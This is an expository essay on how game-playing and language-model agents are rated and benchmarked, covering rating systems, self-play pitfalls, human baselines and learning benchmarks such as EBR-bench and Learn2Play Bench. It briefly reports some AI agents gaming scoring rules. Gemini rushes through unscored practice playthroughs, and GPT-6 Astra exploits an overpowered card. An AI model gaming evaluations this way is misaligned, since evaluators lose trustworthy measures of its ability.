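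*TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2008) uses a single record of games to estimate each chess player's skill in every year. It links neighbouring years, so later games also improve the estimates for earlier years. For a learning agent, this would keep the early losses as evidence about early skill without letting them lower the current rating.

If agents don't learn, giving older games less weight, as Elo does, only loses useful evidence. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) compared four rating methods on more than 1.6 million matches between Pokémon-playing agents. All four methods produced the same top three. From fourth place down, Elo differed systematically from Bradley–Terry, including where their error ranges didn't overlap. Glicko-1, the original version of Glicko, converged to the Bradley–Terry ratings while still updating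 after each game.

### When self-play ratings outrun real strength

All these systems measure strength relative to the players in the pool. If every player is a version of the same agent, the ratings may rise while the agent gets no better against other opponents.

An agent's rating can rise without the agent improving, most clearly when its strategies go in a cycle. Inverse quotes DeepMind's warning that an agent in self-play can forget what it has learned and end up "chasing its tail", with rock-paper-scissors as the example. Suppose version 1 mostly plays rock, version 2 learns to play paper, version 3 scissors, version 4 rock again, and so on. Each version beats the one before in 90% of decisive rounds, which is worth 382 Elo points. Adding up the nine steps from version 1 to version 10 gives a rise of more than 3,400 points. But version 10 mostly plays rock, just like version 1, and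 an outsider who picks at random would break even with both.

Researchers can't detect the cycle from ratings based only on games between neighbouring versions, but they could detect it by having all ten versions play each other. Version 10 would only break even against version 1, and a Bradley–Terry fit to all the results would put the ten versions within about 60 points of one another.

Real games are less circular than rock-paper-scissors, but an agent in self-play still practices only against strategies that its own copies try. OpenAI's 2017 bot for one-on-one Dota 2 had such gaps in its practice. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes how players bought two items that made them faster than the bot at the start and used that speed to kill it early. Several strong players also killed it early by landing three to five quick hits with one spell.

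Even an improvement that shows up in direct matches between two versions of an agent may not show up against people. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) compares a standard configuration of a Pokémon agent with one that searches longer before each move. The longer search won 59.6% of the games between the two. On a public ladder, where the software pairs players and updates their ratings after each match, the longer search won 98 of 175 games (56.0%) and the standard configuration won 95 of 179 (53.1%). *PokaiTrainer* finds no noticeable edge there.

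The ladder test was too small to be conclusive. If 59.6% is taken as a win rate per game, it corresponds to 68 rating points, which should have raised the win rate on the ladder by about 9 percentage points. The observed difference was 2.9 percentage points with a standard error of 5.3, which is compatible with no improvement but also with most or all of the expected improvement.

### Partners who share a code

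In cooperative games, agents can come to depend on their training partners. In the card game Hanabi, players win or lose as a team and see everyone's cards except their own. They may tell each other about their cards only through a limited number of hints. Agents that train together can develop a private code in which a hint about red cards, for instance, also means "play your newest card". The rules don't favour this code over one in which the same hint means "keep your newest card", so separate training runs may settle on different codes.

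Suppose a version of Hanabi has five situations in each game where the players need a shared code, with two equally good codes for each situation. Partners from the same training run always agree and never make a mistake, so they win every game. Partners from two separate runs have a 50% chance of misunderstanding each other in each situation. The third wrongly played card ends the game in defeat, so if each misunderstanding leads to one wrong card, these partners lose half their games.

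A high self-play score in Hanabi supports the claim that two agents can learn to work together. Testing whether an agent can work with someone new requires games with people or cross-play, in which researchers pair agents from separate training runs.

A rating can hide the same limitation. In two of the ten games in Google DeepMind and Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform for matches between language models, each team consists of two copies of the same model. In one of these games, the Coin Game, teammates can't communicate directly and have to infer each other's intentions from moves on the board. A high rating in the Coin Game shows that a model cooperates well with a copy of itself.

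### Games against outsiders

Researchers need opponents from outside the training process so that others can interpret an agent's progress. AlphaZero's developers chose Stockfish, whose strength chess players already knew. A fixed opponent also makes results from different points in training comparable, because only the agent has changed.

A single reference opponent is a narrow test, though, and stops being informative once the agent wins nearly every game. DeepMind (2019) tested AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, on the public ladder of Battle.net, the game's official server, with the same maps and conditions as human players. AlphaStar had to view the game through a camera, as people do, and had stricter limits on how often it could act than an earlier version. It had trained in a league of agents with different strategies and counter-strategies, partly to address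 the problem of cycles. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* reports that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players.

A win rate couldn't have supported this claim about AlphaStar's place among human players. A ladder usually pairs players with similar ratings, so anyone with enough opponents of similar strength will win about half the time once their rating is accurate. The agent in *PokaiTrainer* won 89 of its 150 best-of-three sets (59%) against opponents with an average rating of about 1320. The ratings of its two accounts kept returning to between 1350 and 1400. A player in the middle of that range should win 58% of sets against such opponents, so the agent's win rate is consistent with its rating.

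*PokaiTrainer* reports that range as the agent's strength, although one account briefly reached 1492. Reporting the peak would have been the same mistake as reporting the best of many noisy checkpoints.

The best players run out of equal opponents, and then their win rates stay high. The Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues reached first place on a ladder of more than 5,000 players. It won 199 games and lost 70 (74%) against the two best human players, according to *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*. That record is better evidence that the agent is superhuman than first place alone, because it corresponds to a lead of about 180 rating points over those two players.

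Ladder ratings are an imperfect measure of an agent because the other players change too. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) tested agents on the Pokémon ladder during a weeks-long tournament that required top players to open new accounts. This caused ratings near the top to fall sharply, including those of two of the agents.

An Elo calculation shows why. Suppose an agent with an accurate rating of 1700 meets an equally strong player on a new account rated 1000. With K = 32, the agent gains about half a point for a win and drops 31 for a loss. Its real chance of winning is 50%, so its rating falls by an average of 15 points per game even though it plays no worse. Glicko reduces this effect by giving less weight to results against players whose ratings are uncertain, but the effect still appeared for the agents in the paper,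 which had Glicko-1 ratings.

### Leaderboards for changing agents

Some organisers avoid human ladders and maintain their own pool of opponents. The PokéAgent Challenge of Karten and colleagues, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, ran on a separate server for AI agents. The organisers entered their own agents, including some whose strength against human players was already known. These agents served as fixed reference points and kept matches going when few participants were online. The organisers kept several of the strongest private so that teams couldn't practise against them offline.

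The rules for early losses changed during the competition. In the practice stage, a team could open as many accounts as it liked, so it could abandon a losing record whenever it tried a new method. For the two-week qualifying stage, the organisers reset the ratings and allowed one account per team. In each of two versions of the game, the teams with the highest Elo ratings took two places in the final tournament. The next six places went to the teams with the highest Bradley–Terry ratings, which were based on all of an agent's qualifying battles and required at least 250 of them.

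Karten and colleagues consider the Bradley–Terry rating more accurate, but they included Elo to allow a late comeback. Suppose a team wins 40% of its first 1,000 battles against average opponents, improves its agent, and wins 60% of the next 1,000. A Bradley–Terry fit to all 2,000 battles rates the team as average. Its Elo rating ends about 70 points above average, which is correct for the improved agent. But Elo also rewards luck, because a team could stop playing after a good streak and keep the rating.

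The different ratings mostly agreed in the end. The teams ranked first in the qualifying stage also won the tournament, in which each match went to the first team to reach 50 wins. They won their finals 50–28 and 50–14.

The competition also shows that the same percentage can mean different things in different pools. GXE, a measure from the Pokémon ladder, is the estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. In one version of the game, the team that won the tournament, PA-Agent, had a GXE of about 80% against other AI agents in the qualifying stage. Kadabra3, one of the organisers' private agents, had a GXE of 80% in that version on the human ladder. Because the opponents were different, these figures don't show that the two agents were equally strong, and Kadabra3 finished ahead when both were in the same pool.

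Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe how Game Arena continuously rates language models as new ones appear. By November 2026 it had rated 39 models using 147,015 matches in ten games, including chess, poker and a bargaining game. It periodically refits a Bradley–Terry model to the accumulated matches, giving each game equal total weight. Sites for human players tend to use Elo, Glicko-2 or TrueSkill because people's skill changes over time. Plomecka and colleagues argue that the language models they rate have fixed weights, so old results remain valid.

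That argument requires a rule for what counts as the same player. A model's harness also affects how it plays, so a model with a new harness enters as a new submission, and its old matches no longer count. Eight models got new harnesses, and their ratings rose by between 21 and 101 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose the most, from 46 to 147. If Game Arena had pooled an equal number of its matches from before and after the change, the model's rating would have been roughly halfway between those two numbers and accurate for neither version.

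Dropping the old matches is fair because the rule removes wins as well as losses. An early loss by the same version of a model counts indefinitely, but one under an outdated harness is dropped.

A model's rating can change even when the model stays the same. GPT-5.5 fell from 311 points to 284 between the first release and November, with the same weights and harness. During that time, 16 new models joined and eight returned with better harnesses. Plomecka and colleagues hold the average rating of the 15 unchanged models constant, so one of them can fall only if others in that group rise. The order of these 15 barely changed, and none moved by more than one place.

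One reason for such shifts is that a single rating can't show how strong a model is in each of ten games. Claude Opus 5 is eighth overall but 26th in chess. The choice of matches also affects the overall rating. To save money, Game Arena schedules fewer matches between two models once it is confident which is better, and so spends more of its budget on closely matched pairs.

Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and adding it back under this rule. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their ratings from the full data, because the simulated scheduler gave them even fewer one-sided matches than they had actually played. The models did not learn during the simulation, and luck explained almost none of the difference. A model's rating can therefore depend on which opponents it plays most often, even after adjusting for their strength.

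## Language-model agents that learn between games

Game Arena can keep using a language model's old matches because the model doesn't learn from them. If a harness lets the model carry notes from one game to the next, its early games come from a weaker player than its later ones. Epoch AI's EBR-bench leaves those early games out of the score and measures separately how much they helped. Learn2Play Bench scores every episode in four ways, and the best player on one measure is often not the best on another.

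### Ten playthroughs, of which two count

In EBR-bench, an agent plays the first five in-game days of Earthborne Rangers ten times, and Epoch AI tells it that only the last two playthroughs count. The game has 21 objectives, such as completing a mission or unlocking a reward, which the agent has to discover itself. It can read the rulebook, look up cards and keep a folder of notes. The record of a run soon grows too long for the model to take in, so software condenses it into a summary when it reaches a limit, usually 250,000 tokens. This step, called compaction, can lose details that the agent hasn't written down.

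The first version, from July 2026, used runs of 10 or 30 playthroughs and averaged the scores from the final 20% of each run (the last two or six playthroughs). Epoch AI found no improvement in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below the 20 objectives that an experienced human player reached. Newer models scored a little higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

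GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also handled damage poorly. Damage in Earthborne Rangers, called fatigue, takes cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and lasts about 15 rounds a day. The two models lost 2.1 cards per round and lasted fewer than 8 rounds, while an agent that plays at random lasts about 5.

Players also build a deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. It makes sense to try many decks, since 80% of the playthroughs are practice and don't count toward the score, but the agents tried few. Opus 4.8 tried only a quarter to a fifth as many as two older models, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1. *RuneBench* found that counting every game can penalize exploration, but agents evidently don't explore just because practice is left out of the score.

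In a run of 30 playthroughs where only the last six counted, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut its practice short by ending playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to reach the ones that counted. The scoring rule didn't penalise this, but an average over all games would have included four nearly empty ones. The rushing also distorted the fatigue data, because Gemini ended its days in ways that cause no fatigue. On a plot of fatigue per round, these four playthroughs looked like very careful play.

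### What the better of two adds

On 27 July, Epoch AI switched from the mean of the final 20% to the better of the last two playthroughs, to match a study of human players. In a run of ten, both rules use the same two games, but the new one gives a higher score unless the two results are equal. If the scores are X and Y, then

better of the two = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The first term is the old score and the second is the bonus. Suppose X and Y are independent and normally distributed with the same average and a standard deviation of σ. Their difference has a standard deviation of σ√2, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is 2σ/√π. Half of that is the expected bonus:

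σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

For an agent whose playthroughs vary with a standard deviation of 3 objectives, the new rule therefore adds about 1.7 objectives even if the agent plays no better. The actual increase is probably smaller, because two playthroughs in the same run rely on the same notes and tend to go well or badly together. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 0.40σ, or 1.2 objectives. For models it didn't retest, Epoch AI kept the scores from the old rule, and it warns against comparing them directly with the new ones.

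The new rule can also reverse the ranking of two agents. A steady agent that averages 10 objectives with a standard deviation of 1 gets an expected score of 10.6, while an erratic agent that averages 9.5 with a standard deviation of 4 gets 11.8. The erratic agent should rank higher if its users can try twice and keep the better result, but not if they have to accept the first result.

For about six weeks from 11 August, Epoch AI also ran each model with two compaction limits and published the better of the two scores. This also selects among noisy results, but the effect is milder because each score was typically an average over ten runs. If both limits were equally good and run scores had a standard deviation of 3 objectives, choosing the better score would add about half an objective on average.

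### Subtracting a run without practice

A high score in the last two playthroughs doesn't show that the agent learned anything, since it may have played just as well at the start. Epoch AI therefore added an ablated learning score. An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much it contributed. Here Epoch AI removes the practice:

ablated learning score = better of the last two playthroughs in a run of ten − better of the two playthroughs in a separate run of two

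In the short run, the agent has to score as high as possible from the start. Comparing the beginning and end of a single long run would remove the need for a separate short run, but it would be less fair. Because the first eight playthroughs of the long run don't count, an agent may use them to experiment or, as Gemini did, rush through them. Its low early scores would then exaggerate the improvement.

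Both runs count the better of two playthroughs, which raises the expected score more when the agent's results vary more. This increase cancels out if the results vary equally in both runs. If practice raised the agent's standard deviation from 2 to 4 objectives without changing its average, its learning score would still be about 1.1.

The score can also miss fast learning. Suppose an agent reaches 6 objectives in its first playthrough, works out what went wrong, and reaches 15 in every later one. The better of two playthroughs is 15 in both the short run and the long run, so the agent's learning score is zero. The score measures what eight more playthroughs add to the first two.

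To save money, Epoch AI now uses five runs instead of ten in its larger experiments, which makes the average scores noisier. If run scores varied with a standard deviation of 3 objectives, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of 1.9. A learning score of 2 could then easily be due to chance, while a score of 5 probably wouldn't be.

### Fifteen human players

Between 15 July and 15 August 2026, Epoch AI had 15 people play the same version of the game through a text interface. They came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and some already knew the game. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a 25% bonus for a score of at least 10 and another 25% for at least 15. Two dropped out, and Epoch AI excluded them from the published data. If they left because they were doing badly, the average score of the remaining players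 is a little too high.

Like the agents, the players had ten playthroughs, and only the last two counted. Because ten playthroughs can take 40 hours, players could finish early, but only if they declared in advance that their next two playthroughs would be scored. This kept them from stopping right after a lucky game.

Epoch AI couldn't calculate an ablated learning score for the human players, because nobody can play two scored games and then start again as a beginner. A separate group could have played only two games each, but people differ so much that the comparison would have needed many more participants. Instead, Epoch AI subtracted the better of each person's first two scores from the better of their two scored playthroughs. People knew the first two didn't count, so the difference could exaggerate how much they learned. Epoch AI read the game records and found nobody who treated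 the early games as throwaways. It also expects first scores to be low anyway, because the game is hard to learn.

### From no improvement to almost human improvement

Epoch AI's first ablated learning scores, calculated in the summer, were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other frontier models gained between two and three. Epoch AI had changed the prompt and the harness in the meantime, which may explain part of the improvement. But the newer models also took better notes, which is how one would expect an agent to learn in this test.

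Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, from December, goes further, naming Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. It isn't obvious how this fits with the October result, since a gain of five out of 21 objectives already looks substantial. One possible explanation is that the October figure was the highest among several models and settings, so luck may have inflated it.

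The comparison with people also depends on how Epoch AI calculates the two gains. If it still uses ablated scores for agents and first-to-last differences for people, the human gains are more likely to be inflated than the agents' gains, in which case the real gap would be even smaller than it looks.

Final scores also rose, partly because of the card that Epoch AI has since banned. GPT-6 Astra used it to reach a perfect score in over half its attempts, according to Epoch AI's author page *Benjamin Ou*, which summarises the organisation's October update. Earlier models had also played the card, but none had exploited it fully. Epoch AI tested several other models with and without the card and found no significant difference, so it kept most of the older scores.

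The ban makes the comparison with the best human player less fair, because the chart still shows that player's score from a game that allowed the card.

A perfect score also doesn't show whether Astra discovered the card's power through practice or by reading the card list before its first game. A short run with the card allowed would help answer that. If Astra also scored 21 there, it would have learned nothing from the later playthroughs that raised its score.

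### Four scores for the same episodes

Learn2Play Bench doesn't set any episodes aside for practice. In ten of its 20 games, the agent faces exactly the same situation in every episode. In the other ten, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the hidden rules stay the same. Li and colleagues give each agent three separate trials per game and erase its memory between trials. They divide the agent's score by a reference score for that game and multiply by 100. In 14 of the 20 games, the reference is the best possible score, which is known exactly.

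They then calculate four measures for each game:

- Max is the highest score in each trial, averaged over the three trials.
- Mean is the average score over all episodes.
- Learning Gain is the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few, using two episodes at each end of a five-episode game and three in a ten-episode game.
- Learning Slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, in points per episode.

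Mean is the closest of the four to a cumulative win rate, because every early failure lowers it. Max ignores everything except the peak. Three invented agents in a five-episode game show how the measures treat different learners:

| Agent | Scores in episodes 1 to 5 | Max | Mean | Learning Gain | Learning Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual learner | 20, 30, 60, 50, 70 | 70 | 46 | 35 | 12 |
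| Fast learner | 20, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 60 | 25 | 10 |
| Strong from the start | 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Max is the same for all three. The fast learner reaches 70 after only one episode, yet it has a lower Learning Gain and Learning Slope than the gradual one because its high score in the second episode raises the early average. A higher value on either measure therefore doesn't necessarily mean faster learning, and should be read alongside the curve. The slope also depends on the number of episodes. A steady rise from 20 to 70 has a slope of 12.5 over five episodes but only 5.6 over ten.

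For the overall results, the five hardest games count three times as much as the others. Li and colleagues tested eleven models in OpenCode, an open-source harness that lets a model run programs and save files. These are some of the results, together with two tests in harnesses made by the models' own developers:

| Player | Max | Mean | Learning Gain | Learning Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human record in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
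| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 | 5.66 |
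| Average of all human participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |

The best human records score higher than every agent on Max. On Mean, three of the OpenCode agents score higher than the human records, though Opus 5 does so by only 0.3 points. The two agents in their developers' own harnesses also score higher than the human records on Mean. Among the OpenCode agents, Qwen improves most but ranks fourth on Max.

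Qwen improved by 2.2 points more than Opus 5.5, but that lead is not very secure. Opus 5 had a Learning Gain of −5.1 with the control harness, which erases everything between episodes, so luck or differences in difficulty between episodes must have caused the drop. They could just as well account for Qwen's lead.

### How the best human records were chosen

The "Best human" row in the table combines the records of up to 20 different people rather than showing one very good player. Li and colleagues recruited college students, had 21 to 30 of them play each game, and picked the record with the highest peak in each game separately. The agents' Max is instead an average over all three trials.

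Max is the measure most favourable to people because Li and colleagues used it to select the human records. That choice puts people at a disadvantage on Mean, since a student who scored well in every episode is passed over for one who failed four times and then excelled in a single episode. If Li and colleagues had chosen the record with the highest Mean in each game, the human Mean would have been at least 53.5 and probably higher, and the three OpenCode agents might no longer have been ahead on that measure.

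The students also had a reason to aim for a peak score, since they earned extra money for the highest scores. They played without AI tools or code, while agents in OpenCode could write programs. This helped in Model Auditor, where the player has to predict the outputs of an unfamiliar machine. Opus 5 wrote a program to find the hidden rule and scored 100. In the two best human records for that game, the students tested the machine 40 and 17 times in the first episode, but at most once in each of the last two. Li and colleagues can't tell whether these students were tired, frustrated or confident.

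The best humans still reached higher peaks than the agents, but the average student had a Max of 43.6, lower than every agent configuration in the study except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode.

Li and colleagues suggest that the best people reach higher peak scores than the agents because they explore more. In the fixed games, they compared the top three human records with Opus 5 in six harnesses. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39 (33%), and the agents did so 52 times out of 238 (22%). The evidence is weak, because the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. Selection may also explain part of the difference, since choosing people for their high peaks favours those who set a new best after a drop.

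There is better evidence that people repeated themselves less than agents did. Consecutive episodes had an average similarity of 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents, where 1 means identical sequences of actions. Varying one's actions isn't always good play, though. RedEye, a game about rescuing passengers, requires a long series of steps in the right order, and Opus 5.5 outscored the best human record in it.

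### Rules or particular answers

An agent that improves when a game repeats exactly may have memorised what worked, as the Brute did on Atari. So Li and colleagues made a fixed version of each of the ten games whose situations change, and compared the two versions' Learning Slopes over ten episodes.

Claude Sonnet 5 had a slope of 4.90 points per episode when the situation stayed the same and 2.23 when it changed, so more than half of its improvement apparently depended on seeing the same situation again. Opus 5's slope dropped much less, from 4.10 to 3.51. Ranked by slope, Sonnet would beat Opus on repeated situations but not on changing ones.

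In Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king and has to work out his tastes from what he accepts. GPT-5 Mini and Opus 5 both carried notes from game to game, but only Opus 5's notes would help with the next menu. In one logged trial, GPT-5 Mini wrote that it should always serve the dish in the same menu position, even after the king had both accepted and rejected dishes there. Opus 5 compared the dishes' features and applied the pattern it found to new menus.

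### What a flat curve can mean

If an agent's scores stay level over many games, the simplest explanation is that it isn't learning. In the control harness, it can't be. In other harnesses, the agent may have started near the highest score it can reach, or the harness may be keeping a capable model from learning.

Kimi K3's results show how a high starting score can hide the benefit of experience. With EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's instructions after every episode, its Learning Gain was only 1.8, but its Mean was 48.0, compared with 31.9 in the control harness, which has no memory. With a harness that put the full record of earlier episodes into the prompt, it had the same Mean and a Learning Gain of 16.9. Either EvoTest helped the agent very early or the harness made it play better from the first episode, and Learning Gain can't distinguish between the two.

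In the July results from EBR-bench, the agents were far below the expert's score, so a high start doesn't explain their flat curves. To find out where they were failing, Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide from an experienced player. With it, they reached between 2 and 3.5 more objectives, and a more detailed guide later had a larger effect. The agents could make some use of good advice, but they weren't writing such advice for themselves.

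The harness was at least part of the problem. Changing only the compaction limit moved GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, which is more than most models' later learning scores. Fable 5's score moved almost as far in the opposite direction, so no single limit suited both. However, Epoch AI had also tried code execution and the Claude Code and Codex harnesses in July, without a significant improvement. Those experiments were quick and don't rule out a better harness.

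In Learn2Play Bench, changing GPT-5.6-SOL's harness from OpenCode to Codex raised its Learning Gain from 14.5 to 22.2, with the same model weights. Notes can stop an agent from improving. In GemForge, a game about combining ingredients into gems, Opus 5 with EvoTest tried one combination of advanced gems and failed. Its instructions then included a rule never to try any others, although at least one would have worked. Its scores were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83.

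Li and colleagues argue for keeping full records instead of summaries, because a summary can turn one bad result into a rule, and a full record lets the agent look at the evidence again. With Kimi K3, full records did at least as well as the summarising methods on all four measures, but with Opus 5 they led on none, so how much this matters seems to depend on the model.

Generality Labs, an auditor hired by Epoch AI, made a similar complaint about EBR-bench in July. The auditors praised it as a game benchmark but concluded that, as a test of learning, it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting". Under-eliciting means getting worse performance from a model than it could achieve in better conditions. The auditors had seen agents leave contradictions in their notes and fill the notes with irrelevant anecdotes.

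Epoch AI accepted some of the criticism and rejected most of the proposed changes:

| Suggestion | Epoch AI's response |
|---|---|
| Test agents without notes or compaction | Partly adopted, through the two-playthrough runs |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly | Declined, because organising notes is part of the ability under test |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then dropped them because they cost more and added little |
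| Warn agents before compaction and time it between games | Declined, because coping with compaction is also part of the test |
| Use one compaction method for all models | Declined, to test models with the methods their users would have |

These answers are sensible for measuring how well a model learns with the tools people normally give it. They don't support a claim about the most it could learn, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A flat learning curve in EBR-bench is therefore evidence about a model in a particular harness, and anyone who relies on it in a safety test has to consider that users may build a better harness.

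### An hour of practice before a fixed test

Another way to handle early losses is to have the model put what it learns into a program and then test only the program. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each language model one hour to write a StarCraft bot. During the hour, the model can play any number of practice games, read the logs and change its code. Whatever bot is in its folder when the hour ends then plays 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents. Losses in practice games don't affect the score, but the games use up part of the hour.

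Losing to good opponents seems to be useful practice. Across the nine models, the best predictor of the final win rate was the number of practice games against the seven strongest bots. The top three models began playing those bots early, while their own bots were still losing. The cause is hard to establish with only nine models, because a model that programs better may also be better at choosing opponents. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, as it practised almost entirely against weaker bots and still scored 37%, about level with the third-place model.

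Each model wrote five bots in separate runs. The gap between the best and worst bot was 18 percentage points for Gemini 4 Argon, 9 for GPT-6 Astra and 8 for Opus 5.5. Over 234 games, luck alone could separate the best and worst of five equally good bots by up to 7 or 8 points. The differences between Astra's bots may therefore be mostly luck, but Argon did write better bots in some runs than in others.

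An earlier version of the test used Elo ratings based partly on games between the models' bots. McPheeters replaced them with win rates against the fixed opponents, so that adding new models doesn't change old scores. These opponents still leave room for improvement, since Astra's bots won only 7% of their games against the best three.

SpireClimb, another benchmark from Epoch AI, tests agents on Slay the Spire, a video game in which a player builds a deck of cards while fighting through a tower. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that within a few months, frontier models went from barely being able to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting. That improvement is from older models to newer ones, so it doesn't show that any agent got better by playing.

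In their summary of SpireClimb in *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) don't mention agents carrying anything over from one run to the next, so the win rates are best read as measures of how well agents currently play. GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs at the easiest setting and 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%.

Slay the Spire is almost ten years old, so the models' training data probably includes a lot about it. Epoch AI also had the models play the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. Mantell and Stewart conclude that the scores on the original don't come only from prior knowledge. Learning from one run to the next would show up only as a rising win rate over successive runs, so an overall win rate on an unfamiliar game doesn't measure it.

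### A learning curve that cannot fall

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, follows agents for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. Most involve science, software or other professional work. Eight are games and simulators, among them NetHack, Dungeon Crawl and Wesnoth, according to ByteDance Seed (2026). The agents can submit work repeatedly and get feedback, and the learning curve shows their best score so far. Averaged over all tasks, it closely follows the formula

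S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here S_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that level, and β sets how suddenly the curve rises. With S_max = 60, t_mid = 2 hours and β = 1, the score would be 20 after one hour, 30 after two and 51 after twelve. *EdgeBench* fitted the formula to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict scores for the remaining hours, with a typical error of less than one point on a scale of 100.

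The fit describes the average, not the individual tasks, whose curves include long plateaus, sudden jumps and declines. The formula fitted better as *EdgeBench* averaged more tasks, much as many sudden discoveries can add up to one smooth curve. The close fit does not show that this formula is the right one, because its typical error was 0.390 points and three other S-shaped formulas had errors between 0.398 and 0.404.

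Taking the best score so far also means that the curve can't fall, and it can rise without any learning. If an agent learns nothing and its scores vary around 40 with a standard deviation of 10, its best score will average about 55 after ten submissions and 62 after fifty. *EdgeBench* has evidence that real agents improve by more than luck. Agents that kept working with their accumulated experience did better than agents that repeatedly started from scratch, even though restarting also gives an agent many chances at a lucky score.

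## Comparing a learning agent with human players

People also lose games while they learn, so a human score depends on which of their games count. Researchers can compare an agent's score with a person's first score, a practised player's score or the best score anyone has achieved. In Seaquest, the best learning agent in the first Atari benchmark scored about four times as much as a beginner, but about a thirtieth as much as the professional games tester in the 2015 DQN study by Mnih and colleagues.

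### Two hours of practice against 38 days

Mnih and colleagues let their human tester practise each game for about two hours. The tester then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each, and only these counted. DQN's training games didn't count either, but it trained on 200 million frames per game. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, converts this to 38.5 days of continuous play. That is about 460 times as much practice as the tester had. The comparison shows how well DQN plays after long training, but not whether it learns as fast as a person.

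Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula that became the standard way to report such comparisons:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On a human-normalized scale, an agent that plays at random gets 0%, and one that matches the human tester gets 100%. Researchers can then average results over games with very different scoring. Fan's examples are Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, and Chopper Command, where they go up to 999,900. DQN scored above 75% in 29 of 49 games, and Mnih and colleagues called its performance comparable to the tester's.

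These percentages all depend on how long the tester practiced. Suppose random play earns 100 points in a game, and a tester earns 1,100 after two hours of practice and 2,100 after twenty. An agent that earns 1,600 points gets 150% against the two-hour score and 75% against the twenty-hour score. Researchers who gave their tester less practice would therefore report a higher percentage for the same agent.

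Atari 100k, the later test, gives an agent just under two hours of play, about as much practice as the tester had. But the tester already had years of experience with moving objects, enemies and other video games.

### World records

Fan thinks the tester is the wrong baseline for claims that agents are superhuman, because the best human players score far higher. Fan keeps the formula but replaces the human average with the human world record. Agent57, a later DeepMind program, beat the average-human baseline in all 57 games of the usual Atari set, and its mean score by Fan's measure is 126%.

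Even a mean score above 100% of the human records doesn't show that Agent57 beats most of them. An agent that reached 50% of the record in 56 games and 4,500% in one other would have a mean of 128%. Some researchers therefore cap each game's score at 200% before averaging.

A world record is also the best of a huge number of attempts, and nobody counts the others. Suppose a player's times for finishing a game are normally distributed, with a mean of 13 minutes and a standard deviation of 40 seconds. The best of 1,000 runs will be about 3.2 standard deviations faster than the mean, or just under 11 minutes. That time shows what one player can do in an exceptional run, and a world record is the best time across many players.

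Agents can also have long, uncounted training histories. Some Atari agents have trained on 100 billion frames, which Fan converts to 52.7 years of play, longer than the games have existed. Fan wants a superhuman agent to beat people at learning efficiency as well as final score, and proposes a limit of 200 million frames. That would allow the 38.5 days of play that DQN had.

Comparing a record with a single run by an agent is much less even. Speedrunners try to finish a game as fast as possible, and Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, in *SPEEDRUNBENCH*, set language-model agents the same task in ten games. In one test, the agents had to reach the first badge in Pokémon Blue while watching the screen and choosing actions as they went:

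| Player | Frames to the first badge | Multiple of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 283,474 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 11.8 |

At 60 frames per second, the human record is about 11 minutes and Opus 5's run about 44. Opus 5 lost time partly because its whole team was knocked out twice. A speedrunner with the same bad luck would normally abandon the run, so it would never appear beside the record. The human time seems to come from the opening of a record full-game run, so someone aiming only for the first badge might be faster.

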